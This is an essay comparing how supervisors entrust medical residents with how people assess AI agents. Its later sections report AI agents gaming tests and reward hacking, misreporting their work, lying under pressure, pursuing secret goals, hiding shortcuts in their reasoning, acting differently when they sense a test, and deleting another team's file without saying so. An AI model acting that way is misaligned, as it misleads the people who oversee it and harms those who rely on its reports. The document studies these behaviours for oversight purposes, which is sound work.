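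Parental leave and choice of subspecialty are two other possible explanations, mainly for the gap in case volume. Women take leave more often, but Culican and colleagues cite studies from several countries in which leave did not explain the difference. Subspecialty choice may explain part of it, since residents often seek extra cases in the field they plan to enter. The largest gap in eye surgery, 25%, was in operations to correct vision, a field where only 14% of specialists are women. But nearly all eye surgeons in training need experience with cataract surgery, and women logged fewer of those operations too.

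### Experiments and possible remedies

An experiment could test for bias by showing surgeons the same performance and changing only who they think the trainee is. To study ratings of skill this way, researchers showed cardiothoracic surgeons one video of a trainee joining blood vessels in heart surgery and randomly described the trainee as "he" or "she". To test autonomy, researchers could stop such a video before a difficult step and ask surgeons whether they would let the trainee continue. Nobody appears to have published an autonomy experiment like this for either gender or race.

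Myers, Dasari and colleagues, in *Effects of Gender Bias and Stereotypes in Surgical Training*, ran a study with a double-blind randomized component at three general surgery programs. It tested whether stereotype threat, the worry about confirming a negative stereotype of one's own group, affects trainees' skill. Such an effect could help explain differences in performance, but not why a surgeon would give less autonomy to a woman who performs as well as a man. In the Dutch video experiment, physicians revised their first impressions of ethnic-minority students more than those of other students, but the experiment measured ratings, not autonomy, and the students were not operating.

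Proposed remedies are mostly untested. Meyerson's team recommended educating faculty, and Filiberto and colleagues suggested that surgeons spell out what a resident must do in each procedure to earn the next level of autonomy. Explicit requirements would give surgeons less room to rely on vague impressions, and residents could point to them when asking to do more. But surgeons would still judge whether a resident had met the requirements, and could be stricter with some residents than with others.

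The neurosurgery study has some evidence on a related approach, a teaching program that divides an operation into four zones: the opening, the exposure, the critical portion and the closure. Before each case, the resident and attending agree which zone the resident will focus on. Male residents reported that attendings used the zones for teaching in 87.7% of cases, compared with 74.6% for female residents. Women also reported useful written feedback less often, after 74.2% of cases compared with 80.5% for men.

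Using the zones seemed to help women and their attendings agree on how much autonomy the women had. At the start of training, without the zones, women's odds of a larger mismatch between their own rating and the attending's were 1.61 times men's. With the zones, they were about 1.1 times men's (1.61 × 0.69).

But agreement about autonomy doesn't show that residents were given more of it. Attendings also decided when to use the zones, so those who used them may have been better teachers, or may have used them with residents they already knew well. A multicenter trial could introduce the zones in different departments at different times, in random order, and check whether women then gain as much autonomy as men who perform equally well.

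## Everyday decisions and decisions by committee

Programs can also limit the influence of a biased or unusually strict supervisor by letting a group decide. Every residency program in the United States must have a clinical competency committee. The accreditation rules described in *Reimagining the Clinical Competency Committee to Enhance Education* require the committee to review all of a resident's evaluations at least twice a year, determine the resident's progress on the specialty's milestones (descriptions of performance at successive levels), and advise the program director.

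### From a resident's file to a decision

Committee members do much of their work before the meeting. *Influence of Clinical Competency Committee Review Process on Summative Resident Assessment Decisions* (2018) covers 155 committee members at 14 US pediatric programs. In eight programs, one member read each resident's file in advance, and in the other six, at least two did. The main reader spent a median of one hour per resident. Of the members, 95% used the written comments that supervisors make at the end of a rotation. Files can also contain test results, ratings of single observed tasks, and feedback from other colleagues.

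The member who read the resident's file then presents the resident to the group, sometimes very briefly. Nabors and colleagues cut discussion from 25 minutes per resident to nine by having members propose ratings beforehand. Their study is one of 84 that Ekpenyong, Holmboe and colleagues reviewed in *Investigating the Roles and Impact of Clinical Competency Committees* (2024). Members who have not read the file depend on the reader's summary, and in Dutch pediatrics the resident isn't in the room to correct it.

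Files also have gaps. Maranich and colleagues, cited in the same review, found that committee members gave residents an "average" rating when they had no data. Later readers are likely to assume that someone observed the resident and judged the performance ordinary. Tam and colleagues found that members of a Canadian committee considered the formal records inadequate and relied heavily on anecdotes, impressions and hearsay. The Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada prohibits committees from using such undocumented material, which excludes rumors but also accurate warnings that nobody wrote down.

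The committee assigns a milestone level for each competency and, in some programs, a supervision level for each entrustable professional activity (EPA). *Use of entrustable professional activities for reliable overall entrustment decisions* collected 166,077 supervision levels from 48 US pediatric programs over three academic years. Program directors can overrule their committees. In the pediatric programs in Ekpenyong's review, directors and committees agreed on whether a resident could supervise others 77% of the time at one point and 91% at another. When they disagreed, the director was more likely to choose the lower level of entrustment.

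Dutch pediatric residents start the entrustment process themselves by compiling a portfolio, judging whether they are ready, and asking the rotation director to approve a committee meeting. Smit, van der Velden and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 of these residents for *Residents' Experiences of Learning, Working, and Developing in Entrustable Professional Activity-Based Training*. Residents often took the director's approval as a sign that the committee would say yes, and refusals were rare. The director may therefore largely decide the outcome before the committee meets.

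### How a committee's decision differs from a supervisor's

| | Supervisor on the spot | Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Moments, in the middle of other work | A scheduled discussion of months of records |
| Evidence | This trainee, this patient and today's conditions, partly seen firsthand | Ratings, comments and recollections from many settings, mostly secondhand |
| Reach | One task, with no precedent | Every future task of that kind |
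| Accountability | Answers for the patient and can often still step in | Shares responsibility for the decision, but is not there when the trainee acts on it |

Van Enk and ten Cate, in *“Languaging” tacit judgment in formal postgraduate assessment*, argue that a committee's decision is riskier than an everyday one because it gives up oversight of cases that nobody can foresee. But the supervisor on duty still has to act on the committee's decision. If a committee clears a resident for emergency caesareans and one later goes badly, the obstetrician on call has to deal with it.

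The two kinds of decision also call for different rating scales. After a task, supervisors use a retrospective scale to record how much help they gave or the trainee needed. Examples are the Zwisch scale and the Canadian scale that runs from "I had to do" to "I did not need to be there". Committees use a prospective scale, such as the five levels of supervision, to set how much supervision a trainee will have from then on.

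Van Enk and ten Cate compare this to the distinction in philosophy of language between a statement that reports a fact and one that performs an act. A surgeon who writes "I had to do" reports something true or false. A committee's decision to clear a resident to work unsupervised is closer to a registrar pronouncing a couple married. It succeeds only if other people treat the resident as cleared, and Van Enk and ten Cate cite a report that other departments and hospitals in the Netherlands do not always accept these clearances.

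A committee can't decide how much supervision a resident will need just by averaging retrospective ratings. A resident whose ratings rose from 3 to 5 during the year and one whose ratings fell from 5 to 3 may both average 4, but they do not need the same supervision next month. Retrospective scales also suit some specialties better than others. In Canada and the United States, the law requires anesthesia supervisors to be present during a case, so the rating "I did not need to be there" is a poor fit for their work.

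### Promotion unless something looks wrong

*Making prospective entrustment decisions* (Schumacher and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 members of US committees that judge residents or medical students. The foundation of their decisions was whether trainees knew their limits and sought help, a quality ten Cate and Chen call humility. This makes sense because a committee cannot know what cases a resident will meet and has to rely on the resident to recognize the ones that are too difficult.

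Yet most of those interviewed presumed that trainees were ready to progress and commonly promoted them by default unless they saw "red flags". They wanted good data on performance but often lacked it. *A realist synthesis of prospective entrustment decision making*, which draws on 52 papers to ask what works, for whom, in what circumstances and why, found the same habit of promoting by default. It also found that committees could make deliberate decisions easily when records were plentiful and consistent, but struggled when they were thin or contradictory.

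The researchers then checked this account against practice in *A realist evaluation of prospective entrustment decisions in paediatric residency* (2024), observing four committee meetings and interviewing 18 members across eight sites. They added some detail to their theory but did not otherwise change it. Members worked hard to "do the right thing" for residents, but put more deliberate effort into helping them develop than into deciding whether to entrust them. Four meetings are a small sample, and the researchers were testing their own theory.

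Default promotion is probably the right decision for most residents, because most are ready. Suppose that 10 of 200 residents are not, and that supervisors raise concerns about five of those ten and about nobody else. A committee that promotes the other 195 is right about 190 of them, or 97%, but it also promotes half of the residents it should have held back. A resident who does not recognize her limits is especially likely to be promoted by mistake, since she seldom calls for help and supervisors may never learn that she should have.

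Reading trainees' files more thoroughly may not change many decisions. *Reframing Validity* (Monteiro, Sibbald and colleagues, 2026) describes two Canadian committees that Monteiro attended as a non-voting member. One verified every item in every file, while the other worked from the chair's summaries and spent its time on residents who needed support. Each found at most one trainee who needed further attention. However, the committees reviewed different residents, and neither could find information that supervisors had left out of the files.

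Committees sometimes record that residents are unready. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* (Schumacher, West and colleagues, 2020) followed the levels that committees gave pediatric residents. According to Ekpenyong and colleagues' review, 90% of residents had reached "unsupervised practice" by graduation in only 8 of 17 activities. Another study in the review found that, for five activities, committees expected a lower level of performance at graduation than they expected before entrusting a resident with the work.

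### The day after the certificate

Dutch obstetrics offers the longest test of whether a formal decision changes supervision. Since 2005, its training program has formally entrusted residents with 74 activities, from caesarean sections to delivering bad news. *Formal Versus Informal Judgments* draws on a questionnaire answered by 54 program directors and interviews with 12 faculty members. All but one of the directors liked the system. One interviewee said that once the whole faculty had agreed on a resident's level, they treated it as a fact and did not reconsider it on every night shift.

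Others said that supervisors often let a resident work independently without looking at the records, and that sometimes a resident was entrusted on paper but "everyone still thinks" the resident should not be fully responsible for their patient. A certificate was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. Faculty used it mainly to give feedback and discuss progress in a shared vocabulary.

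These are faculty members' own accounts, and nobody observed what they did. A hospital could test the certificate's effect by comparing how often supervisors came to the bedside in the weeks just before and after a resident received one. The resident's skill would hardly change in that time, so a sudden drop in visits would probably be due to the certificate.

The pediatric residents interviewed by Smit and colleagues also found that supervision did not always match their certificates. Some supervisors seemed reluctant to let them decide when they needed help. Several residents felt they had to justify asking for supervision in fairly simple situations because they were now supposed to be independent. If a committee clears residents because they ask for help, the clearance could make it harder for them to ask.

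Supervisors can also rely too much on a certificate. Al-Diery, Marotti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Numbers*, studied 17 hospital pharmacy interns in South Australia, who needed at least ten documented observations at level 3 (independent, with a supervisor who responds when needed) for each core activity. Once interns had these observations, supervision and feedback declined. One intern said that pharmacists no longer wanted to co-sign the work. Another earned all ten observations for hospital discharges with patients going home on one or two medicines, and later felt "nowhere near competent" to handle transfers and nursing home patients.

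In questionnaires, the same group had rated themselves at level 3 on average for every core activity by the end of the year. The answers may not conflict, since an intern can feel ready for ordinary discharges but not for complicated ones. Another weakness of the counting rule is that it sets a minimum number of good observations but, as described, no limit on poor ones. An intern who merits level 3 only half the time would therefore qualify after about 20 observations.

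The pharmacists and the obstetricians may have responded differently because accepting an intern's certificate spares a pharmacist a routine check, while accepting a resident's certificate means an obstetrician takes on a risk. The studies did not test this explanation, and they also differ in profession, country and tasks.

*Medical Students’ Perspectives on Entrustment Decision-Making in an EPA Assessment Framework* draws on eight focus groups with 27 students between 2015 and 2018. The students said they told supervisors what they did not know, asked for feedback, and pressed supervisors to revise assessments when they thought it appropriate. Long relationships with supervisors made it easier to ask for help. The students' openness is encouraging, since formal consequences might lead trainees to hide their weaknesses. But students who hid their weaknesses might not have said so in front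 of others, and a supervisor who revises an assessment under pressure may be rewarding persistence.

### Correcting bias or passing it on

Combining many supervisors' ratings reduces the effect of any one supervisor's strictness, and some committee members also adjust for raters they know to be strict or lenient. But combining ratings does not remove a bias that supervisors share. If they all rate a group of residents 0.2 points too low, the average will also be 0.2 points too low, however many ratings the committee has.

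The best evidence on committees and racial bias comes from US internal medicine, where programs stopped relying solely on the program director's ratings in 2014 and began using committees. *Adoption of Internal Medicine Milestone Ratings and Changes in Bias* (Gray, Lipner and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of medical knowledge in the five years before and after the change, adjusting for scores on a certification exam whose graders did not know who the residents were. Before the change, Black, Latino and Asian residents received lower ratings than US-born White residents with the same exam scores. Afterward, the gap shrank to less than 0.15 standard deviations for every group except US-born Black residents, for whom it was still 0.26, according to Medical Xpress' *Milestone rating system improved residency knowledge ratings bias* (2023). A gap of 0.26 would move a resident who belongs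 at the 50th percentile down to about the 40th.

The improvement can't be credited to committees alone, because programs adopted more detailed descriptions of each rating level at the same time. The study also covers only medical knowledge, which an exam can check, and no comparable exam exists for honesty or for knowing when to call for help.

The evidence on gender is less clear. An earlier study of eight emergency medicine programs found that individual faculty rated men higher than women at the end of training. Santen, Yamazaki and colleagues, in *Comparison of Male and Female Resident Milestone Assessments*, found that committees across the country rated men and women similarly. The committees may have corrected a bias in individual ratings, or the eight programs may have been unusual.

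Committees can also introduce errors. In the study of 14 pediatric programs, members who gave feedback to all the residents they reviewed recommended less supervisory responsibility than members who gave none. They may have known those residents better or reviewed weaker ones. Ekpenyong's review includes a national study in which 20% of emergency medicine programs gave some residents the same level on every milestone, which looks like a halo effect. In another study, a committee's ratings closely followed its ratings from six months earlier. Some similarity is expected over six months, but members may also have used the old ratings as a starting point.

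Discussion among committee members does not necessarily improve their decisions. *Trust in Group Decisions* (Sapp, Torre and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 42 articles on trust in groups, none of them about health professions education, and adapted Mayer's definition of trust to the members of a group. Its model, still untested, includes members' general readiness to trust, the impressions they bring, and their skill at persuasion. A committee member who trusts a colleague has less reason to question that colleague's account of a resident, and a persuasive colleague who remembers one bad experience with the resident could outweigh an extensive written record.

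### Whether honesty and diligence reach the committee

The qualities that committee members consider most important are poorly documented. ICE Blog's *On the “Defensibility” of Prospective Summative Entrustment Decisions* notes that programs do not explicitly measure whether trainees know their limits and seek help. Of the Dutch obstetrics directors, 81% chose colleagues' experience with the resident as one of the three most important of seven factors in letting a resident work independently, while only 19% chose nontechnical competencies. The survey also found that 59% thought a resident with all 74 certificates was not necessarily a competent gynecologist, and some said the certificates missed communication and collaboration.

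Concerns about a resident's diligence are more likely to reach the committee than concerns about honesty. In a study that Ekpenyong and colleagues summarize, supervisors' written comments about struggling residents mentioned inattention to detail. Van Enk and ten Cate point out that supervisors can be reluctant to put sensitive information in an official record, so they may leave out suspicions of dishonesty. A committee that follows the Canadian rule could therefore have dozens of good ratings for a resident and not know that an attending suspects her of inventing a blood result.

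Committee members seem to fill this gap with what they know personally. In *Key Factors in Clinical Competency Committee Members' Decisions Regarding Residents' Readiness*, Schumacher and Martini found that members judged residents' readiness to supervise others partly by the trustworthiness the residents had shown. Members also considered circumstances such as the number of patients and whether a backup supervisor was available, although ten Cate and colleagues say a formal decision should aim to consider only the trainee.

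Schumacher has called for programs to collect more data on whether trainees know their limits and seek help. Supervisors could note, for example, whether a resident called when a patient got worse, how long she waited, and whether her account matched the chart. But once such notes count toward promotion, some residents will probably make unnecessary calls, and supervisors will have to judge which calls were useful.

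## Honesty, diligence and self-knowledge in AI systems

Like supervising physicians, people who give work to AI systems often depend on reports about work they did not watch. An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction. It may write code or analyze data for hours and then summarize what it did. The reader needs to know whether the summary is true, whether the task was beyond the agent's ability, and whether the agent did all the work. These questions correspond to truthfulness, discernment of limitations and conscientiousness, the three dimensions besides skill that Kennedy and colleagues found in supervisors' judgments of trainees.

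| Dimension | What a supervisor can observe in a trainee | What a person can observe in an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Whether the trainee's account matches the chart | Whether the system's account matches the files and logs it leaves, and its own answers to neutral questions |
| Discernment of limitations | Whether the trainee points out gaps and calls in time | Whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy, and whether it declines or asks when it should |
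| Conscientiousness | Whether the trainee gathers data thoroughly and finishes tasks | Whether it does the work or takes a shortcut, and whether it behaves the same way every time |

Researchers can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times, which no hospital can do with a resident. When they describe some of the results as lying or cheating, they mean measurable behavior, whether or not the model has anything like human motives.

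### Telling a lie from a mistake

When a resident's account doesn't match the chart, the attending often can't tell whether the resident lied or was mistaken. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, distinguished lies from mistakes in language models. They asked a model about a fact three times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. They also asked about the same fact in a situation that gave the model a reason to state something false. If that answer contradicted the belief, they counted it as a lie.

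One of their examples is whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). The table shows how the method would classify each combination of answers.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Belief | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Correct | Honest |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Correct | Lie |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Wrong | Honest mistake |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | Wrong | Lie that happens to be true |

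A test that checked only the final statement would pass the last model and fail the one that made an honest mistake.

The ten models with published lying rates lied in 27% to 63% of the examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Developers have since replaced these models, so the rates are out of date. The result is still a reason not to infer honesty from knowledge, which would be a form of the halo effect.

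The test has two gaps that matter for supervision. It covers false statements but not omissions, and one Chicago attending worried more about omissions than about fabrications. Some of the examples also involve writing text that could mislead other people, such as a press statement, and a model that writes one may be following its user's instructions rather than deceiving the user.

A more direct check compares an agent's account with the work itself. In November 2026, peralice tested a new Anthropic model on tasks that offered a chance to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). Automated graders marked some of its solutions as cheating, but the model's descriptions of them seemed so honest that peralice at first suspected a fault in the graders. The numbers in the descriptions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions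 did, so anyone who had read only the descriptions would have cleared the model. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a couple of days' work.

### Training a model to admit misconduct

Developers can also train models to report on themselves. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to answer each of 385 factual questions correctly in one example and wrongly in another. In both cases the model also learned to say truthfully, when asked, whether its answer had been true.

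They then gave the model longer tasks with a second goal that it was told to keep secret. In one task, the model had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly using only one expensive airline. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether it had a hidden goal. They scored the answers with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if questioning catches most hidden goals and raises few false alarms. The original model always denied having a hidden goal and scored 0. The retrained model scored 0.98, although its training had involved only factual errors.

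The retrained model pursued the hidden goals as successfully as before. It was like a resident who keeps skipping examinations but admits it when the attending asks. The model also admitted to goals it had failed to carry out, so an admission was evidence only of what it had been told to do. Because the researchers had written the goals into the instructions, the model could simply repeat them, so the experiment does not establish that a model could report a goal it had picked up in training.

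Asking the model a multiple-choice question and then more open ones got the most information, while starting with an open question led to more denials. Asking whether the model had done harm worked less well than asking about hidden goals.

Self-reports may work less well for discouraging misconduct than for detecting it. *hacktrace* (2026) compared two penalties for cheating while a model learned to write code. Late in training, 1.6% of the model's passing solutions still involved cheating when the penalty was based on its self-report, compared with 0.1% when the penalty was based on a detector that had learned from the model's behavior. The difference is small, with a confidence interval of 0.1 to 3.2 percentage points.

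### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, much as a surgical trainee may describe each step aloud. Someone who reads the reasoning may learn that the model is about to take a shortcut, even if the model doesn't mention it in the final answer.

An accident at Google showed how training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable as evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* how a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to what a model wrote in its reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

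Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), adds that signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. So most of the 61% drop would have come from the model writing less about shortcuts it still mentioned. Someone who counted suspicious words would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving.

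The evidence comes from one small training run that was not part of any production model. In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about constant, which supports Google's explanation.

Cheng also notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, did unusually well on a test of whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. The more control a model has, the more its reasoning resembles a case presentation, in which the speaker chooses what the listener hears. A shortcut mentioned in the reasoning is still good evidence that the model took it, but the lack of any mention is weaker evidence that it took none.

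### Calibration

A supervisor learns whether a trainee knows her limits by comparing her doubts with the outcomes. The same comparison can be made numerically for an AI system. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right. A person has time to check only 20 of each system's answers, and starts with the ones the system is least confident about.

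| System | Stated confidence | Correct answers | Errors the person catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 80% for every answer | 80 | About 4 of 20 |
| G | 90% for 80 answers, 40% for the other 20 | 72 + 8 = 80 | 12 of 20 |
| H | 99% for every answer | 80 | About 4 of 20 |

H is badly overconfident. F and G are both perfectly calibrated, but only G helps the person decide what to check. F's confidence is the same for every answer, so the person has to choose 20 at random, as with H, but at least knows from F's confidence that one answer in five is wrong.

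A trainee like F knows she makes mistakes but doesn't recognize when she is making one. She might sincerely tell her attending that she is still learning, then fail to call about a patient she has misjudged. In a trainee or an AI system, admitting fallibility in general is therefore a poor substitute for doubting the specific judgments that are likely to be wrong.

Calibration can also mislead when the work changes. A system that is well calibrated on exam questions may be overconfident about a messy request from a client.

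### Declining to answer and asking for help

Confidence is useful only if it affects what the system does. Whether a system learns to decline to answer depends on how training scores its answers. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, declining earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *w* points. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns *p* − *w*(1 − *p*) on average, so it scores better than declining only when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*).

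- If wrong answers cost nothing, even a wild guess is worth making.
- If they cost three points, answering pays only above 75% confidence.
- If they cost nine points, it pays only above 90%.

A model trained without a penalty for wrong answers has no incentive to admit ignorance. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) offers a way to check, before training starts, whether a reward will teach a model to make claims it can't support, and proposes a training schedule to avoid this. The experiments used small models on a synthetic task, a code task and grade-school math, so it is unclear how well the method works for large models and open-ended work.

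A refusal can also be mistaken for humility. Some models in the study by Ren and colleagues gave evasive answers under pressure, which the researchers recorded separately from lying. A model that avoids an awkward question may be able to answer it, like a resident who changes the subject when the attending asks about a missed test.

A system has to notice a problem in its work before it can ask for help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models tasks from their own research organization, Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Like the anesthesia trainee who had not foreseen that a patient's weight would make it hard to reach a vein, Astra would not have known to call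 for help.

Asking a model to review its own work may not solve this. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better work by humans. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which more capable models were no less biased toward their own output, and sometimes more biased. A more skilled model may therefore be no better at noticing when someone else should take over.

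Even when an AI agent consults a person, the person may not really be making the decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with an AI agent. The researchers randomly chose which of two options the agent would favor, and the analysts chose that option 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have chosen it about half the time.

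Dr. Gardner rejected Chad's plan over the phone, but a more persuasive resident might have talked her into it. Calling for help protects the patient or client only if the person who answers can form an independent opinion.

### Shortcuts and thoroughness

A conscientious resident does the dull tasks that nobody will check. In AI agents, researchers have mainly studied the opposite, called reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the work properly.

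*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, a test that gives agents programming tasks whose automated checks contradict the instructions. No honest solution can pass every check, so a perfect score means the agent took a shortcut. An attending could test a trainee in a similar way by asking for the result of a blood test that the laboratory never ran.

Current models differ widely in how often they take shortcuts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results that the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took shortcuts in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one example, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was using and finished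 without reporting the deletion.

Gray Swan used 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. Repetition shows whether a model behaves consistently in the same situation, but not how it will behave in a new one.

In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the inference stated in the title. A high rate of cheating is a reason for concern, but a low rate in one set of tests is only modest reassurance. In peralice's tests, Fable 5.2 almost never cheated in most environments, and nearly all of its cheating occurred in two environments.

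Work can also be incomplete without any cheating. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work from Surge AI, which sells training data, a client named Anna asks whether to sell her home in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly answered that both dates would qualify for a tax break worth up to $250,000, but it did not mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale was delayed. Someone who checked only the answer to her question would have missed the omission.

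### The same agent alone and in a team

Most tests examine one agent at a time, but agents increasingly work in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked on programming problems in which one check was faulty. They could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the check, but they were told not to write code just to pass it.

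Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7% broke this rule when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The record may have done two things. It suggested that cheating was permitted, and it showed agents code that passed a check that no correct solution could pass. Both seem to matter:

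- A sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with no example of a cheat, led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record did. This supports the first explanation.
- When an added line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. That is a large drop, but most agents still copied code they had reason to think was unacceptable, which supports the second.
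- An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated too.

The habit could also carry over to a new problem with an empty record. The cheating rate there was 70% among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted and 32% among those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the rate for agents without that exposure.

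Warnings from honest agents helped, especially early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. After one warning the number was 12, and after two warnings it was 2. Once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, however, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty check in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that would be accepted, much as a conscientious trainee would tell the attending that a test result looked wrong. Yet the same model cheated about 30% of the time in peralice's tests. The tasks differed, and Vaid's instructions stated the rule explicitly. Either result alone would have been a poor guide to how the model behaves in the other setting.

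Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty check, so it is unclear how often cheating would start and spread in ordinary use. But the results are strong evidence that an agent's diligence depends on its surroundings. A supervisor judging whether a resident is careful has a similar problem if the resident's last team was careless, because the resident's work there may reflect the team's habits.

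### When training rewards the cue

Trainees also manage impressions, and some may do so when they narrate an operation. Supervisors can still learn something from such behavior, partly because trainees find it hard to keep up an act for years in front of many colleagues. Developers can reward an AI system directly for a particular behavior, many thousands of times, and every copy of the model then has that behavior.

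Training AI systems to show a cue can make that cue useless as a sign of anything else. In an invented example, half of all systems are careful and half are careless. Careful systems report 80% of their errors and careless ones report 20%. If a system has made an error and reports it, the chance that it is careful rises from 50% to 80%. If developers then train all the systems to report errors, and both kinds report 95% of them, a report leaves the chance at 50%.

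But the reports have become more useful. Users used to learn of half the errors, on average, and now learn of 95%. Similarly, the retrained GPT-4.1's admissions exposed hidden goals but were not a sign of better conduct. So it matters whether someone wants the behavior for its own sake or as evidence of a quality that is harder to see.

Training can also make a model's reasoning a worse guide to both its shortcuts and its general honesty. Google's penalty changed what the model wrote about shortcuts but did not make it take fewer. Dragan and Popa give this as an example of why Google does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. A developer can keep one kind of evidence out of training in this way and use it only for checking. A hospital has less control over what residents learn to display, because residents can see what their supervisors praise.

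Models may also behave differently when they see signs that they are being tested. In one of the environments where Fable 5.2 cheated, peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, and the cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This test covered only one environment, and the model may have treated such an obvious hint as an instruction to behave well. But models can also pick up signs of testing without a hint. According to a post collected by the newsletter Latent Space, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 mentioned a grader in its reasoning in 65% of long programming environments.

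For an AI system, the equivalent of an attending's backstage oversight is to examine randomly chosen samples of ordinary work and compare the system's account with the files it changed. These checks can find only what the files and logs record, but the system has less opportunity to prepare for them than for a recognizable test.

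## Credentials, track records and graded permissions for AI systems

Sampling an AI system's ordinary work takes time, so people often start with evidence they can get sooner, as supervisors do with an unfamiliar trainee. Benchmark scores and safety reports can support presumptive trust, and a few good answers can create initial trust, but grounded trust takes months of use.

### Benchmarks and safety reports

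A benchmark, a standard set of tasks on which developers compare models, becomes a poor credential once models improve beyond what it can measure. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic was less confident than before in its risk assessment of an unreleased model because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements. Similarly, if every resident gets full marks on an exam, an attending knows they have all reached some minimum but can't use the exam to decide which of them could manage a harder case.

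Researchers have no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. A good score on a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the test.

A safety report is like a letter of reference, except that the company selling the model writes it. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the company later raised that rating to low because its original report had overlooked the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk, but it now considered other, similar problems more likely. A reader has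 reason to consider a company more candid but less thorough after such a correction.

### Low risk because of limited ability

Outside reviewers can check a developer's account, much as an accreditor checks a medical school. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment, the possibility that models pursue aims nobody intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

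Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

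A supervisor reasons similarly when she lets a new student take a history from a healthy young woman with a cough. In Mayer's terms, she perceives little risk, so she needs very little trust in the student. Her decision is almost no evidence that she would leave him alone with a man who has chest pain.

The comparison between trainees and AI models stops holding as ability grows. Supervisors usually have more reason to trust a trainee who becomes more skilled. But if a model is safe mainly because it cannot do much damage, each gain in skill weakens the case for relying on it, unless evidence about its conduct improves at the same time. While it lasts, limited ability still protects even against a model that behaves badly on purpose.

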